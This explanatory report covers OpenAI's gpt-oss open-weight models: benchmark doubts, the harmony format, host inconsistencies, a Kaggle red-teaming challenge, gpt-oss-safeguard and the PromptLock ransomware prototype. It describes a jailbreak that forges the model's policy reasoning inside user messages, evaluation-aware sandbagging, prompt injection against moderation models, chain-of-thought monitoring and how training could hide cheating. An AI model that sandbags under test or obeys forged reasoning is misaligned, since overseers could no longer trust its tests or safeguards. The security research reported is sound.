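Several users suspected that OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to do well on benchmarks and neglected everything else. This could mean that OpenAI let the test questions into the training data, which would make the scores worthless. It could also mean that OpenAI gave the model a lot of practice on the kinds of problems benchmarks contain, in which case the scores would be genuine but little evidence of how well the model does other work.

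There is some evidence that gpt-oss's mathematics scores don't come from leaked questions. The model card gives June 2024 as the knowledge cutoff, and the AIME 2025 competition took place in February 2025. If gpt-oss had memorised older papers, it should have scored clearly lower on the newer one. Without tools and at the high setting, gpt-oss-120b scored 95.8% on the 2024 competition and 92.5% on the 2025 one, a difference of only about one question in thirty. The smaller model's score barely changed. This isn't conclusive, because OpenAI doesn't date the problems it used in the later phase of training, and one year's paper can be harder than another's.

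The suspicion of heavy practice is better founded. OpenAI says it focused on science, mathematics and programming, and the models are much better at those subjects than at recalling facts. One user, Isopropylpod, claimed that gpt-oss-120b sometimes did worse than Qwen models with around 30 billion parameters on private or unconventional tests. Artificial Analysis found no particular weaknesses across most of its tests, but these leaned towards the kind of reasoning gpt-oss does best, so it and Isopropylpod could both be right.

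A more specific theory was that OpenAI had trained gpt-oss mainly on synthetic data, which is text written by another language model. Users compared gpt-oss with Phi, a family of small Microsoft models that were trained largely on such text and also had good scores and patchy knowledge. The developer Kalomaze thought that OpenAI had probably done this to avoid copyright trouble. Others suggested that synthetic text would contain less harmful material and make the model harder to jailbreak. phil111 accused OpenAI of removing popular knowledge so that gpt-oss wouldn't compete with ChatGPT.

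All of this is conjecture. OpenAI doesn't mention synthetic data in its account of how it trained the released models. A model trained on synthetic text might have thin general knowledge, but so might a small model trained on ordinary text with a heavy emphasis on science. An outsider can't tell from the model's answers which explanation is right, but OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the data information that OSI asks for.

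### The harmony format and why hosts got different scores

Another problem for developers who used gpt-oss through a hosting company was that the same weights could perform very differently from one host to the next.

One possible cause was harmony, a new format that OpenAI designed for gpt-oss. A language model reads a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, so the format has to mark where each message starts and who wrote it. Harmony does this with special tokens and gives every message one of five roles. If instructions conflict, the model should prioritize the system message, then the developer's messages, the user's, its own earlier messages, and finally tool output.

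The format also divides the model's output into three channels. Suppose a user asks whether to take an umbrella, and the developer has supplied a weather tool. The model writes its chain of thought in the analysis channel and requests the forecast in the commentary channel. The host's software has to detect this request, run the tool and add the result to the conversation. The model then writes its answer in the final channel, the only one users should normally see. If the software makes a mistake, the model may not get the forecast, or the user may see the raw reasoning, which OpenAI warns can contain made-up or unsuitable material. The host also has to delete old reasoning as the conversation goes on.

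Willison liked the design, especially that each marker had its own token, which he hoped would make the models harder to confuse. But most existing software, including his own, wasn't ready for the format. OpenAI wrote in the model card that using it correctly was "critical" to getting the best from the models.

In August 2025, Artificial Analysis ran the AIME 2025 competition 32 times on each of several hosts, always with gpt-oss-120b at the high reasoning setting. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, gives the median scores:

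| Host | First results | 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Fireworks, Together.ai and three others | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | Not listed |
| Google Vertex | Not listed | 83.3% |

On a thirty-question test, that is a range from 28 correct answers to 11. CompactifAI's result probably has nothing to do with harmony, because the company sells heavily compressed versions of models. Azure's has little to do with it either. Lucas Pickup of Microsoft explained that Azure had been running vLLM, a program for serving models, in an old version that ignored the customer's reasoning setting and ran every request at medium. His explanation fits Azure's score of 80.0%, which is exactly what OpenAI itself got for gpt-oss-120b at medium. Microsoft fixed the fault within days.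 Amazon's shortfall had no public explanation at the time.

Harmony was at most part of the cause of the uneven results, though many people blame it for them. It was one of several things a host could get wrong, and in the only case with a confirmed cause, the problem was an ignored setting.

The differences between hosts were large enough to affect people's opinions of the models. Havard Ihle tested both models on WeirdML, his benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. gpt-oss-120b scored 35.5% when a routing service chose the host, usually Groq, and 40.2% on Fireworks. gpt-oss-20b scored 35.9% on Fireworks, about the same as the larger model scored through the routing service. Some of the bad reviews from the first week may have been due to the host rather than the model.

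Results can also vary when developers run the model themselves. ndurner reported in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* that gpt-oss-20b's results on security tests sometimes differed by ten percentage points or more between a consumer graphics card and a data-centre GPU running different software.

OpenAI responded by publishing a test that hosts can use to check features such as tool calls, but the problem persisted a year later. On 4 August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an index that compares each host with a copy of the official weights that Artificial Analysis runs itself. On the tool-calling questions, its copy of gpt-oss-120b scored 37%, while some hosts scored only 22%. Artificial Analysis attributed the gap to differences in how hosts read and format tool calls, which is the clearest evidence that the format did cause trouble. It also found that some hosts'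 copies wrote far fewer reasoning tokens than they should have at the same setting. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro, however, matched the reference copy.

Developers who buy gpt-oss-120b have to choose among a dozen companies, and the cheapest may be selling a noticeably worse model under the same name. This takes away some of the convenience of open weights. With o4-mini, they buy from OpenAI, which has every reason to run it properly.

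### How many people use it

OpenAI can't count the users of gpt-oss, because copies on other people's machines send it no data. Download counts are a rough guide at best, because one company may download the same file hundreds of times and another may serve thousands of customers from a single copy.

Early interest was high. By 19:05 UTC on 5 August 2025, about two hours after the first news reports, 1,772 people had bookmarked OpenAI's gpt-oss code on GitHub and there were 123 copies of the project, according to Ecosyste.ms. These figures measure curiosity more than use. Willison found three companies hosting gpt-oss-120b on the first day and soon added two more to his list. By 20 August, Artificial Analysis was comparing eleven.

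Lambert had predicted that researchers would keep using Qwen almost exclusively because OpenAI had released no small base models. The Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* reported that Qwen was the most common starting point for other models on Hugging Face, with about 2.5% of all models there built on it. gpt-oss therefore had a smaller share, though it was too new for a fair test.

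The best sign of continued use is Artificial Analysis's August 2026 index, which includes a model only if enough companies offer it. The index began with only gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which had come out that June. Hosts pay for the hardware they use, so they would have little reason to keep offering a year-old model that nobody wanted, particularly when newer open models of similar size scored higher. Mowshowitz guessed in the first week that gpt-oss wouldn't have many worthwhile uses. He seems to have underestimated the demand for a cheap, fast model with a permissive licence, although the index doesn't cover how much traffic those hosts get or what their customers do with the model.

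## What the weights have been used for since release

Most uses of gpt-oss leave no public record, because organisations that run the models on their own premises don't have to disclose what they use them for. When OpenAI announced the models, it named AI Sweden, the telecoms company Orange and the data company Snowflake as early partners. It had been exploring uses with them such as running the models locally for data security and fine-tuning them on specialised data, but it gave no results. Publicly described uses include safety research, content moderation and a piece of ransomware that was briefly mistaken for the work of criminals.

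### Why OpenAI left the chain of thought alone

OpenAI put no direct training pressure on either model's chain of thought. If a model writes a plan to cheat on a programming task in its reasoning, a monitor, meaning a person or second model that reads the reasoning, can catch it. If the developer penalises such plans during training, the model may learn either to stop cheating or to stop writing about it, and a developer who sees only innocent reasoning can't tell which. OpenAI holds that monitoring helps detect misbehaviour as long as nobody has trained the reasoning to look good.

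In a harmless example, OpenAI told gpt-oss-120b never to say the number 5 in any form and to use a decimal between 4 and 5 instead. A user then asked what "chive" becomes if "f" replaces "ch". The model wrote "five" repeatedly in its reasoning while it worked out how to obey, and then answered "about 4.73". If OpenAI had trained the reasoning to follow the same rule, it would have been harder to see what the model was doing.

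The reasoning in gpt-oss still shows the effects of safety training. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, a security team at the University of Chicago, spent about 15 hours trying to get gpt-oss-20b to answer harmful requests. They found it exceptionally robust to black-box jailbreaks, which rely on prompts alone. The model's reasoning usually had the same simple structure and often cited its "policy" when an attempt failed, and it sometimes cited a made-up policy when one succeeded.

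This is what one might expect after deliberative alignment, but if the model refuses because it recalls a rule, an attacker may be able to change its answer by making it "recall" a different one.

### The $500,000 challenge

OpenAI tested for this sort of weakness on a large scale with a public competition on Kaggle, a data science contest site. The competition opened on release day and took entries for three weeks. Contestants could submit up to five flaws in gpt-oss-20b, each with repeatable experiments. Experts from OpenAI and other leading laboratories judged the entries and awarded $500,000 in prizes. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, noted that the contest rewarded "novel" vulnerabilities, meaning ones not identified before. That is a sensible way to find new problems, but it gives contestants little reason to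 measure how common the known ones are.

OpenAI's red-teaming challenge drew more than 5,900 participants and over 600 entries, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) from MCML, a German research centre. MCML member Shuo Chen was on one of the top 20 teams, which studied how attackers can get around safety mechanisms that depend on a model's reasoning. Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance software, won a top-ten place and concluded that businesses need to govern the whole systems they build around models as well as the models themselves. That conclusion favours the company's own product, but OpenAI had made much the same point in its model card.

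The most informative entry may be one by Charles Ye and Jasmine C. *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, by ndurner, names it as a favourite. Ye and his teammate added text to a user's message that imitated the model's reasoning about its policy, and this often led the model to comply. To find out why, they trained a classifier on the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it reads) to recognise which role in the harmony format a piece of text belonged to. The classifier labelled the forged text as the model's own policy reasoning, although it was in the user's message.

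Willison had hoped harmony's special tokens would make the models harder to confuse, but the result suggests that gpt-oss-20b identifies the speaker partly by the text's style. The experiment needed open weights because OpenAI doesn't let outsiders read the activations of its hosted models. The attack also worked on o4-mini, a hosted model with many more users, so what researchers learned from the open model applied there too.

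This is good evidence for the research benefits that OpenAI and Greenblatt expected, but it helps attackers too. Someone who wants to forge the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's hosted models can now study gpt-oss to see what that reasoning probably looks like. OpenAI can retrain or replace a hosted model once it knows about the flaw, but existing copies of gpt-oss will still have the flaw.

The same trade-off came up in a wider argument in July 2026, when more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing in part that open models let people discover and fix vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that it seemed "at least as likely" that open weights would make safeguards harder to develop, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack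 oversight*. The forged reasoning supports the companies' claim about discovering vulnerabilities, but it supports their claim about fixing them only for models that someone can still update.

ndurner entered the competition too, and received an honourable mention. According to ndurner, in *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*, the judges singled out the work on "evaluation-aware sandbagging", in which a model that seems to be under test holds back. If gpt-oss does this often, ordinary safety tests may understate what it can do. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning is probably less exposed to the problem, since it rewarded the model for succeeding, and ndurner's finding concerns only the smaller model.

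The contestants were looking for flaws in a model that still had its refusals, unlike the one OpenAI used in that experiment. Jailbreaks matter little to a skilled criminal who can fine-tune the refusals away, but they matter more to a company that puts gpt-oss in a customer service product and has to worry about what its customers will type.

OpenAI promised to publish a report at the end of the challenge, along with an evaluation dataset based on the validated findings. The dataset would be more useful than the individual write-ups, because other developers could use it to test their own models for the same flaws.

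### gpt-oss-safeguard

On 29 October 2025, OpenAI released two fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which classify content according to a written policy. They have the same Apache 2.0 licence as the original models.

gpt-oss-safeguard takes a moderation policy and a post, reasons about how the policy applies, and classifies the post. A conventional moderation classifier has to infer the policy from thousands of posts that people have labelled as acceptable or not, so a website that changes its rules needs to collect new labels and retrain it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating. If the forum's moderators decide to allow discussion of cheating in single-player games, they can edit a sentence of the policy and run the model again.

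The approach comes from Safety Reasoner, a tool OpenAI uses on its own products. OpenAI trained the tool by reinforcement learning, rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. The company says that in some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of its total computing. Before releasing gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI worked with the safety organisation ROOST, the chat service Discord and others to test the models.

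The scores in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) come from three tests:

| Model | Several policies at once (accuracy) | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
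| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The first test looks worse than it is. The model gets several policies at once and scores a point only if it classifies the text correctly under every one of them. With five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would score 0.86⁵, or about 47%. (OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so this is only an illustration.)

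The other two tests use the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of flagged items that deserved it, with recall, the share of offending items that the model flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A model with 90% precision and 77% recall would score 83%, roughly what gpt-oss-safeguard got on the 2022 set.

Fine-tuning raised the larger model's score by almost 14 points on the test with several policies, but gains on the other tests were only two and a half to four points. OpenAI found it "especially surprising" that such small models outperformed GPT-5 on that test, though the 20b model did so by 0.4 points, and GPT-5 did better than both on ToxicChat. For a small website, the more useful result is that gpt-oss-safeguard-20b did about as well as the larger version on two of the three tests and needs far less memory.

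OpenAI made all these measurements itself, and it acknowledged two drawbacks. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and reasoning about every post is slow and expensive. OpenAI limits the cost on its own services by using small, fast classifiers to pick out the posts that need a closer look.

Another possible problem is that some people will try to fool the moderator by hiding instructions in their posts. In OpenAI's test of whether a user can talk the model into saying "access granted", gpt-oss-safeguard-20b resisted 51.2% of the time, compared with 63.9% for the ordinary gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI considers this less important because users aren't supposed to chat with these models, but users do write the posts the models read. The test used ordinary chat, so it doesn't measure how often instructions hidden in posts would work.

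As with gpt-oss, OpenAI did not directly train the chain of thought. A moderator can read it to see where a verdict went wrong, but shouldn't send it to a user as the official explanation, because it can contain rules that aren't in the policy.

### PromptLock

Copies of open models with their refusals removed are easy to find. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which refers to a way of removing refusals. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has such a version.

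On 26 August 2025, three weeks after the release of gpt-oss, the security company ESET reported what it believed was the first AI-powered ransomware, which it called PromptLock. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them. According to Infosecurity Magazine, someone had submitted Windows and Linux versions of PromptLock to VirusTotal, a site that checks suspicious files.

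The ransomware PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b to write its attack code, which ordinary ransomware already contains. It sent the model fixed prompts and ran the short scripts that the model returned. Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025) describes scripts that searched the computer, inspected files, copied them off the machine and encrypted them. The model is too large to install unnoticed on a victim's computer, so an attacker would run it on a separate server and have the infected machine connect to it.

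Two days later ESET learned that the program was a research prototype. Md Raz, a doctoral candidate at New York University, and his colleagues had built it, under the name Ransomware 3.0, to show that language models could carry out a whole ransomware attack (NYU Tandon School of Engineering, *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*). The OECD's AI incident database entry, *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), states that nobody had used it maliciously and that it had caused no actual harm.

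PromptLock is therefore not a case of criminal misuse, but it does show that the smaller gpt-oss model could write working parts of an attack, and it appeared within weeks of the model's release. An attacker might prefer open weights because OpenAI would not see prompts sent to the attacker's own server. The model also writes new scripts on each run, which may make them harder for antivirus software to recognise.

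The prototype is much weaker evidence about whether gpt-oss made ransomware more dangerous. Criminals have had effective ransomware for years without language models. The researchers planned the attack by writing the prompts in advance, and the tasks begin once the program is running on the victim's machine. PromptLock is consistent with gpt-oss-120b's failure on OpenAI's cyber range, because writing a script to list files is far easier than breaking into a company. Another open model might have written the same scripts, so the prototype doesn't show what gpt-oss added.

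### Misuse that nobody can see

Anthropic recently disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned the accounts and reported them. It could do this because Claude runs on systems that Anthropic oversees. If the same people had used gpt-oss on their own computers, OpenAI would have had no logs to search. (A company that hosts gpt-oss may keep logs, but an attacker can choose to avoid it.)

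A count of reported incidents will therefore make hosted models look worse than open ones, even if people misuse both equally often. If investigators trace one in a hundred incidents to the model the attacker used, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that a hundred incidents would produce no reports. The share traced may be even lower for fraud or ordinary hacking, where the victim sees only an email or a stolen file.

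Harm at the scale of the High threshold, with thousands of casualties, would be much harder to miss. But sixteen months without such a disaster is only weak evidence against a small risk of one. If a release raised the yearly chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points, there would still be a better than 99.8% chance of getting through sixteen months without the extra disaster. Someone who believed on the day of the release that the added risk was zero, or that it was 0.1%, should be about as confident of that now.

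The public record of benefits is also incomplete. Research successes get more than their share of attention because researchers publicize them, as Holistic AI did with a press release about its prize, while criminals hide what they do. But OpenAI also can't see when a hospital or bank runs gpt-oss locally to keep its records private. The documented benefits, in research and moderation tools, are real but modest, and PromptLock is a demonstration of possible harm. These cases don't measure the total benefit or harm from the weights.

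### Whether there will be another

When OpenAI announced gpt-oss, it did not promise a successor, saying only that it would listen to developers and might one day offer the existing models through its own API. In April 2026, OpenAI's Hugging Face page still presented gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b as its new open-weight language models. The following month, in *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*, a user on the company's forum asked for a 48-billion-parameter version trained on the output of the hosted GPT-5.5.

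OpenAI had probably not released another general open-weight language model by early November 2026, fifteen months after gpt-oss. The releases it listed between 9 July and 4 November include GPT-5.6, several versions of GPT-6 and an image generator, but no open-weight model. The announcements from 21 October to 10 November in its *Product News and Updates* don't include one either. gpt-oss-safeguard is a specialised version of gpt-oss rather than a successor.

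OpenAI's strongest models are now poor candidates for open release. OpenAI said that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This puts Astra at the Critical level of OpenAI's current framework, which requires safeguards that the company could not enforce on downloaded copies, so it could hardly publish the model's weights.

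OpenAI's recent policy proposal *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, written after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which advances in AI may favour the people protecting computer systems. OpenAI wants them to find and fix weaknesses before offensive capabilities become widely available. Publishing the weights of a model that is very good at hacking would shorten that period, although defenders could download it too.

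A smaller model that stays below High would avoid this difficulty but create a commercial one. On short hacking tasks, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 has already matched a hosted model that OpenAI treated as High. A new gpt-oss clearly below High might therefore be worse than GLM-5.2 at hacking, and perhaps at programming in general, which requires many of the same skills. Developers would then have less reason to switch from Chinese models. OpenAI could still compete on price and size, or publish more specialised models like gpt-oss-safeguard.
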